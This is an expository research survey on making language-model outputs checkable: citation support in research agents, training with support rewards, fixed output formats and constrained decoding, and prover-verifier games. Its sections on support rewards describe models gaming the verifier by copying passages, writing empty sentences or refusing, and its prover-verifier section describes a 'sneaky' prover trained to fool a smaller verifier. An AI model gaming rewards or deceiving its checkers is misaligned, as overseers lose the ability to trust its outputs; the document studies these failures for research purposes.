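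In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open-source systems that each divide work among several components. In one system, AI-Q, the component that extracts passages from single documents made mistakes in 3.8% of its outputs, while the component that summarizes all the documents from a search made mistakes in 62.0% of its sentences. Extraction is an easier task with a simpler test, so this comparison exaggerates the difficulty of synthesis. However, in another system, MS-Agent, a component that summarizes one document at a time had an error rate of only 0.9%.

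In AI-Q's final reports, about 31% of the errors were statements that the writing component's inputs did not support. The rest were citation errors, such as a missing citation for a statement that matched the inputs. Hirsch and colleagues require a sentence to cite every source its support depends on, so the overdue claim would count as an error if it cited only two of its three sources. A filter that deleted every sentence with a citation error would therefore delete many statements that the inputs supported.

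They tried two simple fixes on AI-Q. One gave the model that writes the report extracts from single documents, instead of notes that combined several documents, and left the combining to that model. The other added an instruction not to use information without a citation.

| Version of AI-Q | Report quality | Statements with full support | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.6 | 64.5% | 87.6% |
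| Extracts instead of notes | 52.4 | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Citation instruction | 52.6 | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Support improved by about five points, while report quality barely changed. The standard errors for support were three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but there is no sign that improving support required lowering quality. However, the quality score may not be sensitive enough to detect such a trade-off. A third system, TrajectoryKit, received about the same quality score as MS-Agent, although citations supported only 7.1% of its statements, compared with 28.5% of MS-Agent's. Hirsch and colleagues also did not count how many conclusions the reports drew from several documents.

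In O-Researcher, an early stage of training led the model to produce longer and more complex research, but citation accuracy fell from 44.3% to 29.1%. Reinforcement learning then recovered some of that loss, raising accuracy to 32.0%, and increased the number of effective citations to 26 per report, compared with 9 for the original model.

Some designers put synthesis in a separate category. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a prompt that requires the model to give a source and page for every claim and to label each statement as a direct finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles. In *ScholarStack* (2026), a system for scientific agents, each conclusion across papers comes with its scope and a list of the facts that support, oppose or limit it. A program rejects the conclusion if it cannot find the cited facts, and a separate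 review judges whether those facts support the conclusion. Under either scheme, a model could state the overdue claim as an inference. Someone would still have to check it, but they could use the label to decide where to focus.

### When support becomes the reward

A citation rule in a prompt leaves the model's habits alone. Pham and colleagues tested what happens when support becomes a training reward. They gave each model a question and a few passages and asked for an answer in its own words, without citation markers. The experiment therefore concerns support by the passages, and the models did not have to cite anything. A 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck verifier judged each sentence, and the reward was

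R = (number of supported sentences) / (number of sentences).

Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half its words lie in stretches of five or more words that also appear in the passages. Any other sentence is authored. If an answer has n sentences, of which n_c are copied and n_a are authored, let

- s_c be the share of the copied sentences that the verifier accepts,
- s_a be the share of the authored sentences that it accepts, and
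- ρ = n_c/n be the share of all sentences that are copied.

The verifier then accepts n_c s_c + n_a s_a sentences. Dividing by n gives

R = ρ s_c + (1 − ρ) s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a).

The reward therefore rises with copying whenever the verifier accepts copied sentences more often than authored ones. Suppose an answer has five copied sentences, all supported, and five authored ones, four of them supported. Then s_c = 1, s_a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, so the reward is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.9. If the model copies all ten sentences, the reward is 1, even though it is no better at writing supported sentences of its own.

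The gap appeared in every model and dataset tested. In samples from Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, the verifier rejected 15.3% of authored sentences and 4.2% of copied ones. In another dataset, human labelers found errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. Copying is therefore a fairly reliable way to avoid errors, and the verifier is not simply mistaken when it accepts copied sentences more often.

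Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward, with and without common safeguards. In the table, "empty sentences" is the share of supported authored sentences that the verifier would accept from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Exact match measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the text.

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
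|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Support reward only | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6 |
| With a drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| With a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |

When trained with the support reward alone, the model came close to the maximum reward while its answers became much worse. By the end, 81% of its answers contained no sentences of its own. Copying can't account for the whole increase in reward, however. At the acceptance rates in the original samples, an answer made entirely of copied sentences would earn about 95.8, but the trained model scored 98.9, so it must also have become more selective about what it copied or wrote.

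Llama-3.1-8B took a different shortcut, with answers that shrank to about eight words, often "A film was made" or "A song was released". These answers scored 99.8 on the reward but 0.5 on exact match.

### Penalties that moved the problem

The penalty for drifting from the original model kept copying near its original level, but refusals more than doubled and answers became shorter and less informative. This fits the reweighting formula, which favors outputs that get more reward no matter how strong the penalty is.

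The copying penalty subtracts λ times the share of copied words from the reward. To remove the advantage of copying, Pham and colleagues set λ to the gap s_c − s_a, which was 0.071 on this model's training questions. Copying fell sharply, but the model refused to answer almost two-thirds of the questions. The average reward was still 92.0, so the verifier must have accepted most of these refusals as supported. Across all the datasets and models, nearly half of the refusals under this penalty were to questions that the passages answered at least in part.

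Another method, direct preference optimization, trains a model to prefer the answer with the higher support score in each pair. It raised copying to 53.4%. When Pham and colleagues used only pairs with nearly equal amounts of copying, copying still rose to 44.9%. A developer therefore can't eliminate the increase just by balancing the training examples.

Part of the problem is that GRPO applies the same advantage to every sentence in an answer. Among the sentences whose probability it changed, GRPO would have raised the probability of 75.5% of the authored ones that were supported and informative, but also of 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones.

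### Giving credit only for authored sentences

Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, judges each sentence separately and pays nothing for copying or padding. It works as follows:

1. The model writes eight answers to a question.
2. A string-matching program gives each copied sentence a credit of 0.
3. The verifier reads each remaining sentence with only the question as evidence. If it accepts the sentence, the credit is 0.
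4. The verifier reads the other sentences with the passages and returns a probability p of support. The credit is 0 if p is 0.5 or less, and otherwise 1 − ln p / ln 0.5. A probability of 0.6 earns 0.26, and 0.95 earns 0.93.
5. The program subtracts the average credit of all the sentences in the eight answers and divides by their standard deviation. The result is the sentence's advantage, and training applies it to every word of that sentence.

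If at least one sentence receives credit, every copied, empty or unsupported sentence gets a negative advantage. Training therefore no longer rewards adding such sentences to a good answer or penalizes a good sentence for being in a bad answer.

Pham and colleagues tested the method on all 20 combinations of four models and five datasets. The share of authored sentences with errors fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported authored sentences per answer rose by a median of 46%. They measured these changes with verifiers that were not used in training. The table gives averages over the five datasets, before and after training.

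| Model | Authored sentences with errors | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.7% → 2.9% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 28% → 22% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.0% → 5.4% | 2.2 → 3.0 | 30% → 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.9% → 10.9% | 1.1 → 1.6 | 38% → 25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% → 16.1% | 0.9 → 1.6 | 40% → 25% |

The other training methods also lowered the error rate, by 31% to 36% at the median, but in 55 of 60 cases the model also copied more, wrote less, wrote emptier sentences or refused more often. Models trained with Authored-Sentence Credit did none of these in any of the 20 combinations. People who checked part of the result without an automatic judge found 24.8% of the trained model's authored sentences unsupported on one dataset, compared with 33.2% for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B.

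Readers may not notice much overall improvement in the answers. Two language-model judges rated them about equal to the original model's, with win rates of 51.0% and 49.1%. Human annotators compared 75 pairs and preferred the new answer 22 times and the original 12 times, with the rest tied. The method's main achievement is reducing errors without making answers less useful, which none of the alternatives did.

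Each test in the method helped. Without the copying test, Qwen3.5-9B's share of copied words rose to 33%, above its original level. Without the test for empty sentences, the error rate on a set of experts' questions rose from 3.7% to 7.5%.

The largest model had 9 billion parameters, so nobody knows whether a frontier model would find a way around these tests. The method also discourages justified refusals. The original models refused 575 times, and in 85.4% of those cases the passages did not contain the answer. The trained models answered most of these questions anyway, and a judge that compared the two responses usually preferred the refusal. Pham and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for refusing when the passages lack the answer.

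### A paraphrase can earn more than a conclusion

The copying test only compares strings of words, so a close paraphrase of one passage counts as authored. The pump example shows how this could work against synthesis. Suppose the model's answers to "What happened to the pump?" contain four sentences, with invented probabilities of support:

| Sentence | Result of the tests | Credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
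| The last service took place in March 2019. | Copied | 0 | −0.79 |
| Something happened to the pump. | Empty | 0 | −0.79 |
| The pump had its last service in March 2019. | Supported, p = 0.95 | 0.93 | +1.66 |
| The pump was 16 months overdue for service when it failed. | Supported, p = 0.60 | 0.26 | −0.09 |

Training strongly reinforces the paraphrase. It slightly discourages the overdue claim, even though that claim passes every test, because the verifier's lower confidence puts its credit below average. If every supported sentence earned the same credit, both sentences would have an advantage of +1. Pham and colleagues tried that version on Qwen3.5-9B, and error rates rose on all five datasets. Graded credit therefore improves reliability, but it also gives less credit to claims that combine evidence if the verifier is less confident in them. This verifier also checks long passages in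 chunks, which makes scattered evidence easier to miss.

One of their measurements suggests that the verifier is biased toward sentences close to a source. They sorted authored, informative sentences from two untrained models by similarity to the nearest sentence in the passages. The verifier accepted 91.4% of the most similar third and 74.8% of the least similar third. This doesn't prove bias, because sentences that depart further from the source may also be wrong more often. Even so, a reward based on these verdicts favors close paraphrase.

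Even so, the trained models' authored sentences were no closer to the nearest source sentence than before training, and near-copies became rarer in 17 of the 20 combinations. These results are mildly reassuring about paraphrase, but they are weak evidence about synthesis, because a sentence can use new wording and still report a single fact from a single passage. The models were also prompted to use only information stated in the passages, which may have discouraged inference from the start.

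*Super Research* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, includes a measure that penalizes reports for relying mainly on one source throughout. This measure can catch a summary of one document presented as a survey, but a report could also summarize ten sources in turn without connecting them.

A more direct test would run the verifier on each passage separately and then on all of them together. If it accepts a sentence only when given all the passages, the sentence probably depends on more than one passage. Comparing the number of such sentences before and after training would show whether Authored-Sentence Credit preserves them. People would still have to separate real conclusions from sentences that join two facts with "and".

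## Requiring a fixed output format

Developers often need another program to read a model's output. For example, a filter can check citations more easily if each claim and source number has its own labeled field. The most common format for this is JSON, in which an answer might read {"months_overdue": 16}. A schema lists the fields an answer must contain and the kind of value each may hold.

A fixed format can make answers less accurate, because the model has to solve a problem and follow the format at the same time. It can also lead the model to leave out a conclusion that the format has no place for.

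### Asking for a format and enforcing it

A developer can describe the format in the prompt, which the model may or may not follow, or enforce it with constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In constrained decoding, a program compares the text so far with a grammar, which is a set of rules for valid strings. The program sets the probability of any token that would break the rules to zero and rescales the rest:

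P_masked(token) = P(token)/Z for allowed tokens, and 0 for all others,

where Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Engineers call this masking. If the schema requires a whole number of months, the model cannot write "unclear", however probable that word was.

Masking makes an answer readable to software, but not necessarily correct. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested this on function calls, in which a model names a function and supplies its inputs. Enforcing a schema raised the share of Qwen3-8B's calls with a valid format from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Two other models already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcement didn't make their calls more accurate.

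A mask also looks only one token ahead. Suppose a form accepts only a bare number, and a model without a mask starts its answer with "14" 60% of the time and with "16" 40% of the time. After "14" it usually corrects itself. The mask blocks the correction:

| Output (invented figures) | Without a mask | With a mask |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 36% | 40% |
| 14 | 6% | 60% |
| 14, or rather 16 | 54% | 0% |
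| 16 months | 4% | 0% |

A person reading these outputs would count 94% as correct without the mask and 40% with it. A program that accepts only bare numbers would count 36% as correct without the mask and 40% with it. The mask therefore seems very harmful under lenient scoring and slightly helpful under strict scoring.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes slower decoders meant to keep the valid outputs in their original proportions. In this example, such a decoder would output 16 about 86% of the time (36 out of 42).

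### What a model cannot compute without writing

A strict output format can also leave a model no room to write out its intermediate reasoning. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that this limits the problems a model can solve, however well its developers train it.

A model produces each token by passing the input through a fixed number of layers. A longer question gives each layer more to process but doesn't add layers. If a calculation needs more successive steps than the layers provide, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them to produce later tokens.

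The proof uses several terms from complexity theory:

- A circuit is a network of simple gates that turns input bits into output bits. Its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output.
- A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number.
- TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same for inputs of any length. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the length, and a program with very little memory must be able to generate the circuit for each length.
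- NL is the class of yes-or-no problems that a machine can solve by guessing, with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length.
- Graph reachability is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way arrows. A machine can guess the path arrow by arrow while remembering little more than its current position, so the problem is in NL.

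Reachability is also one of the hardest problems in NL, meaning that if it were in TC0, every other problem in NL would be too. The two classes would then be equal, and most complexity theorists believe they are not.

Now suppose a grammar allows only a finite set of answers, such as "yes" and "no". The proof has four steps:

1. The longest allowed answer has some number of tokens, N, so the model takes at most N steps for a question of any length.
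2. By an earlier theorem, a threshold circuit of some constant depth C can reproduce one step of the model. This assumes that the precision of the model's internal numbers grows only as the logarithm of the input's length.
3. Masking multiplies each token's probability by 0 or 1, which a constant-depth circuit can also do.
4. Stacking the circuits for all the steps gives a depth of about N × C, which doesn't depend on the length of the question.

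A TC0 circuit can therefore reproduce everything the model does. Unless TC0 = NL, no model under this grammar can solve reachability for networks of every size.

Banerjee and colleagues restore the lost power by changing the grammar to allow reasoning of any length before the formatted answer. They rely on another earlier theorem about Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. By this theorem, a transformer (the usual design for a language model) with suitable weights can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The number of tokens can now grow with the question, so step 1 no longer holds. A Turing machine can solve reachability in a polynomial number of steps, so a suitable transformer can solve it by writing that many tokens.

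The facts behind a multi-hop claim resemble a path in such a network, with each fact as an arrow. But the theorem is about networks that grow without limit, so it doesn't show that a claim with three facts is too hard for a model. A model may well be able to work out the overdue claim within its layers. The theorem also applies only to finite sets of answers, so it doesn't cover a JSON form with a free-text field for reasoning.

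Banerjee and colleagues let models reason freely and masked only the text between a start marker and an end marker. They tested nine models on word problems with algebraic answers. When the mask applied from the first token, leaving no room for reasoning, the models scored 0 to 8 points lower than when they reasoned freely without a mask. They did about as well as when they answered immediately without a mask, so most of the loss came from the missing reasoning. When the models reasoned freely and only the answer was masked, they scored 2 to 10 points higher than when they reasoned freely without a mask, partly because fewer answers had invalid syntax.

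### Measurements that seem to disagree

If masking caused most of the accuracy loss in practice, a better decoder could remove it. Lee and colleagues tested this with six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on problems in mathematics, science and logic. The models answered freely, then with a prompt that requested a format, then with the same prompt and a mask. Requesting the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. The schemas included a reasoning field, and the graders looked for the answer even in badly formatted output, so little of the loss can have come from a lack of room for reasoning or from unreadable answers.

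Formatted answers were usually shorter than free ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers most often became wrong when the format made the text much shorter or much longer. This suggests that requiring a format disrupts how a model usually works through a problem, although the questions that produce large changes in length may also be harder.

Recent closed models largely avoided this loss. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano scored slightly higher on average when the prompt requested a format, while the older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. In one case, though, masking sharply reduced accuracy. GPT-5.4 nano fell from 88.9% to 29.5% on mathematics when Lee and colleagues enforced XML, another format with labeled fields. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Enforcing JSON didn't have this effect.

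In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) switched the mask on and off while keeping the prompt and expected format the same. Across ten open models, masked answers were at least as accurate as unmasked ones. But the scoring counted even correct JSON as wrong if the model wrapped it in code-formatting marks. Gemma2-9B's score on school mathematics rose from 0% to 86.7% with the mask, mainly because software could read almost none of its unmasked answers.

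When a model already followed the format, the mask made little difference. In one task, the models had to join the last letters of four names. Qwen3-8B scored 75.6% with and without a mask that enforced only the JSON format. Its score rose to 79.6% when the mask also required exactly four letters, a rule that gave the decoder extra information about the answer.

The format itself could still lower scores sharply. On the same task, Qwen3-1.7B scored 9.8% when it had to reason inside a JSON field, but 65.2% when it reasoned freely and the mask covered only the final answer. For the larger Qwen3.5-27B, the scores were 93.3% and 95.7%. These results support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the format matters more than the mask.

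Verma reached the opposite conclusion after testing three models on 200 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Free answer | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Loss from masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

Part of the disagreement may come from comparing averages with individual models. Lee and colleagues' average of 1.6 points includes some large losses. For example, SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 points on mathematics when they requested JSON and 22.8 when they enforced it.

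Masking can also remove reasoning that a prompt alone would allow. Nguyen and colleagues found that models sometimes ignored a request for only JSON, wrote out a full solution, and added the JSON at the end. A mask that applies from the first token prevents this. If Llama-3.1-8B had been doing the same, it would have lost its written reasoning when Verma turned on the mask. Verma doesn't print the schema with these results, so this is only a guess. Qwen3-8B still scored 93.9% with the mask on, which would be surprising if the schema left no room for reasoning, so Llama may have had room to reason but not used it.

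### When masking cannot lower accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that masking does no harm under certain conditions. They hold the prompt and the reasoning fixed and mask only the answer. Let Y* be the correct answer, written as a sequence of T tokens, and let Z_t be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t of that sequence. Then

P_masked(Y*) = P(Y*)/(Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y*),

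because each Z_t is greater than 0 and at most 1. In the invented example, both numbers are allowed at the first step, so Z_1 is 1. After "16", the model stops 90% of the time, so Z_2 is 0.9. The probability of a bare "16" rises from 0.36 to 0.36/0.9, or 0.40.

The key assumption is that Y* satisfies the constraint. If it doesn't, its masked probability is zero. Y* also has to fit as an exact string of tokens, so an answer with the right meaning but the wrong punctuation counts as wrong, as "14, or rather 16" does in this calculation.

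The guarantee doesn't extend to masked reasoning. The mask may remove good lines of thought as well as bad ones, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it can help or hurt. Lee and colleagues' schemas put the reasoning inside the masked text, so the small loss they measured doesn't contradict the proof.

### Small models and long forms

Fixed formats seem to hurt small models most. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models of up to 1.7 billion parameters on simple problems in arithmetic, logic and text handling. Enforcing a schema with only an answer field raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

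Much of this loss wouldn't matter to a program that can use only valid output. The share of outputs that were both valid and correct fell from 12.0% to 11.0%, while the share that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. A program that checks only the format is a very weak verifier, and enforcing the format makes that check useless because every output passes.

In a calendar task, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote valid JSON every time, whether or not Ray enforced the schema. But its accuracy fell from 91.5% to 48.0% when he did. In 102 of the 104 failures, only the duration was wrong. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a 180-minute meeting.

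Nguyen and colleagues' proof implies that a mask shouldn't do this if the model's usual correct output fits the schema token for token. The decoder may have blocked the way the model normally writes a correct record, for example by requiring a different field order or spacing, but Ray doesn't establish the cause. The effect also depends on the model, since SmolLM2-1.7B became more accurate under enforcement in the main experiment.

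In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) proposes that formatting and reasoning compete for limited capacity, so a format does little harm to a model with capacity to spare. To test this, Fan prompted for the same detailed analysis in ordinary prose and in a long JSON form, without masking individual tokens. The form had fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification, and the answer. The table shows accuracy on difficult mathematics problems.

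| Model | Free reasoning | Detailed prose | Long JSON form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The prose control shows that the long instructions caused only part of the loss. Much of Haiku's loss occurred because 49% of its JSON answers reached the 2,048-token limit. With a limit of 8,192, its accuracy rose to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising it barely helped, so competition for capacity is a more plausible explanation for that model's loss.

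The evidence that strong models are immune is weaker. Two later runs of Sonnet with the long form scored 60% and 63%, which Fan attributes to changes in the provider's service. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, but the difference was only seven problems and could be due to chance.

Schema length also explains why the results for Haiku 4.5 seem to conflict. The model gained about a point in Lee and colleagues' tests, which used a short schema with one reasoning field and one answer field. It scored 90.3% with a similarly short schema in Fan's tests, compared with 86.0% for free reasoning in the same set of runs. Removing the reasoning field can lower scores much more than using JSON does. GPT-4o scored 58.7% with both fields but 17.0% with only an answer field.

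### Reasoning first and formatting later

The most reliable remedy is to let a model finish reasoning before it formats its answer. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then convert the answer to the required format in a second pass. Compared with writing in the format directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Letting models think in hidden text before answering helped in 43 comparisons but hurt in 11. Fan found that reasoning first and formatting afterwards recovered about 80% of Haiku's lost accuracy and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Developers can also separate solving from explaining during training.

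A second pass helps with prose too. When Lee and colleagues asked five models to write in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting, a language-model judge scored the writing about 5 to 16 points lower. The scores stayed low after a program removed the markup, so the writing itself had become worse. Converting a finished text to LaTeX in a second pass recovered more than half of the loss for four of the models. Letting the models use hidden thinking did not eliminate the loss.

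### A form with no place for the conclusion

The reasoning tests explicitly require each answer, so they cannot detect omissions. A fixed format can cause omissions when it violates the assumption in Nguyen and colleagues' proof.

Suppose the engineer asks what happened to the pump, and a schema requires a list of records, each with a claim and one source number. The three basic facts fit this format. The correct record for the overdue claim would cite sources 1, 2 and 3, but the schema allows only one. If the model would cite all three sources 80% of the time without a mask, masking reduces that to zero. A more capable model would do no better, because the mask blocks the correct record.

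The model can still write the claim and cite source 1, but the mask then forces it to end the field before it can add source 2. This leaves a true claim with inadequate support. A program that checks only the format would accept this record, while a verifier that compares the claim with source 1 should reject it. If the verifier's verdict is also a training reward, the model learns to list the three facts and leave out the conclusion.

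The developer can repair the schema by adding fields for premises and inference:

| Record | Kind | Source or premises | Inference | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stated | Source 1 | None | The last service took place in March 2019. |
| 2 | Stated | Source 2 | None | Service is due every 24 months. |
| 3 | Stated | Source 3 | None | The pump failed in July 2022. |
| 4 | Inferred | Records 1, 2 and 3 | Service was due in March 2021, and July 2022 is 16 months later. | The pump was 16 months overdue for service when it failed. |
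| 5 | Judgement | Record 4 | Pumps without maintenance are more likely to fail. | Neglect probably contributed to the failure. |

The correct answer now fits the form. The premises and the inference come before the claim, so the model can work out the number of months before stating it. The list of premises must have no fixed maximum, because a limit of two would exclude the overdue claim again.

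The new fields also make the conclusion easier to check. A program can confirm that the cited records exist and redo the date calculation. A verifier can read all three premises together instead of searching for them. The label on the neglect judgement shows that the judgement needs a different kind of check.

The developer also has to decide whether every answer must include an inferred record. If the record is optional, a model under a strict verifier can still leave it out. If it is required, a model with nothing to infer has to invent a conclusion or fill the field with a placeholder, as GPT-5.4 nano did with its answer field. Asking open questions under both rules would show which one preserves more correct multi-hop conclusions.

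## Training solutions to be checkable by a smaller model

Developers can reward a large model for writing solutions that a small model can judge correctly, without fixing the form of those solutions in advance as a schema does. One way to do this is a prover-verifier game, in which the large model (the prover) writes solutions and the small model (the verifier) scores them.

The game comes from interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory from the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a trustworthy verifier with limited computing power questions a more powerful prover that may be lying. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that the verifier can solve many more kinds of problem this way than it could alone, with little chance of being misled. Anil and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks in 2021, using simple yes-or-no tasks. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM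 outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models that write out solutions to school mathematics problems.

### Completeness and soundness

Let v(x, z) be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for solution z to problem x. A prover π is checkable if it meets two conditions:

- Completeness: for every problem x, the solution π(x) is correct and v(x, π(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover π′ from the same family of models, if π′(x) is incorrect, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

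A false rejection violates completeness, and a false acceptance violates soundness. Soundness is harder to test because it covers every wrong solution a model of the same family could write, including those no model has written yet.

Interactive proofs allow a small chance of error. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition in which some prover can convince the verifier of any true claim with probability at least 1 − ε_c, and no prover can convince it of a false claim with probability above ε_s. Neural networks don't provide these guarantees, so Kirchner and colleagues look for approximate versions, with a helpful prover that is usually right and usually accepted, and a verifier that a limited set of attacks cannot fool.

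### Roles, rewards and rounds

One prover plays two roles, helpful and sneaky, depending on its prompt. Both roles reward solutions that the verifier scores highly, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The incorrect solutions give the verifier difficult mistakes to learn from.

In the theoretical version, any solution that fits the prover's role earns more than any solution that doesn't, and among those that fit, a higher score from the verifier earns more. The verifier commits to its scoring rule first, and the prover then gives its best reply. Kirchner and colleagues prove that this game has an equilibrium exactly when completeness and soundness both hold. Soundness must hold because if the verifier gave some incorrect solution a score above zero, a prover in the sneaky role could earn more by writing it, so the players would not be at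 an equilibrium. The proof assumes the prover can produce any solution to any problem, and real training at best approximates the equilibrium.

Training alternates between the two models:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples come from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions.
2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning on a separate half of the problems, in both roles.
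3. The new prover's solutions join the verifier's examples, and the next round starts both models again from their original weights.

The reward that worked best in practice departs from the theory. Let V′ be a solution's score minus the average score of the prover's solutions to the same problem. If V′ is positive, the reward is V′ for a solution that fits the role and −V′ for one that doesn't. If V′ is zero or negative, the reward is −1 in either case. Here is an invented example for the helpful role:

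| Solution | V′ | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Incorrect but plausible | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correct but hard to follow | −0.8 | −1 |
| Incorrect and confused | −1.2 | −1 |

Under this reward, a correct solution that is hard to follow earns less than a plausible mistake, so a model can give up accuracy for a higher score. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. The two roles quickly developed different styles, and the verifier could probably tell them apart by style without learning to recognize mistakes.

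The OpenAI game rewards the sneaky role for finding false acceptances but has no role for finding false rejections. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) analyzes a related game in which one model finds evidence and another decides whether to rely on it. A helpful searcher always offers the easiest sufficient evidence, so the second model has no incentive to accept anything harder. The paper proposes adding noise to the evidence during training, which makes sufficient evidence harder to recognize. In the OpenAI game, the original prover's correct solutions stay in the verifier's training data and may partly serve this purpose.

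### Legibility lost and partly recovered

Kirchner and colleagues first trained a prover only for correctness. Its solutions grew longer and worked through each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although their final answers were still correct.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) measured the effect on readers by giving 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. The study dropped four people who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements. People made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. The increase was greatest on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where readers most need to catch mistakes.

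As the rounds of the prover-verifier game went on, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, the solutions were as legible as the original model's, and more of them were correct. This suggests that legibility to a small model can carry over to people, at least for school mathematics.

The game raised accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee put the final accuracies at about 60% with the game and 80% with correctness training alone, which would mean the original model started near 40%. The 20-point difference is the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable as well as correct.

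The size of the legibility tax depends on when training stops. Kirchner and colleagues could have stopped the correctness-only run earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but more legible, but they knew of no principled way to choose a stopping point. The human test left out problems for which a prover had produced only correct or only incorrect solutions, about a third of the problems in each round.

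A solution that is easy to judge isn't always pleasant to read. In one of OpenAI's samples, a girl is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, and the girl's father is five times as old as the girl. The original model finds the father's age in two sentences. After five rounds of training, the prover takes nine, several of which only repeat the question or introduce the next step. The extra sentences may be less welcome to someone who just wants to understand the solution than to a reader with 45 seconds to find a mistake.

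### How small the verifier can be

Kirchner and colleagues varied the computing power used to train the verifier, as a fraction of the prover's. Training went much the same way at fractions from 1/1,000 to about 1/60. At 1/10,000 it became unstable and produced weak provers with poor legibility. One of these provers answered a question about a father's age with pages of repeated phrases and a dollar amount.

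When the verifier was as large as the prover, accuracy was high but legibility was poor, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool. This may be because a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. But a very small verifier may be unable to check the work.

These limits are tentative. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mix of training examples only for the verifier at 1/1,000, so the other sizes might work with better settings. The human results for the equal-sized verifier come from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected their judgements.

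A similar pattern appears when a small model uses a larger one's reasoning to solve problems. In *Tandem* (2026), guidance from a 32-billion-parameter model raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 59.9% to 67.1%, while the large model alone scored 82.1%. The models worked together best when the gap between them was moderate.

### A solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their measurement exaggerated the tax, because the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation to the verifier. They suggested training a second model to turn the finished working into a legible solution. This would protect accuracy and avoid putting training pressure on the working, since such pressure might teach a model to hide its intentions.

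Kim and Lee built a system they call a decoupled prover-verifier game. They first train a solver for correctness alone and then freeze it. A translator then uses the problem and the solver's solution to rewrite the solution for the verifier. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer. In its sneaky role, it must argue for an incorrect answer, and it receives the correct one so that it can avoid it.

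They also change the definition of completeness. The verifier must accept every correct solution the prover gives, but the prover no longer has to be correct every time. A prover can then be perfectly checkable and still get some problems wrong, as long as the verifier rejects the wrong solutions.

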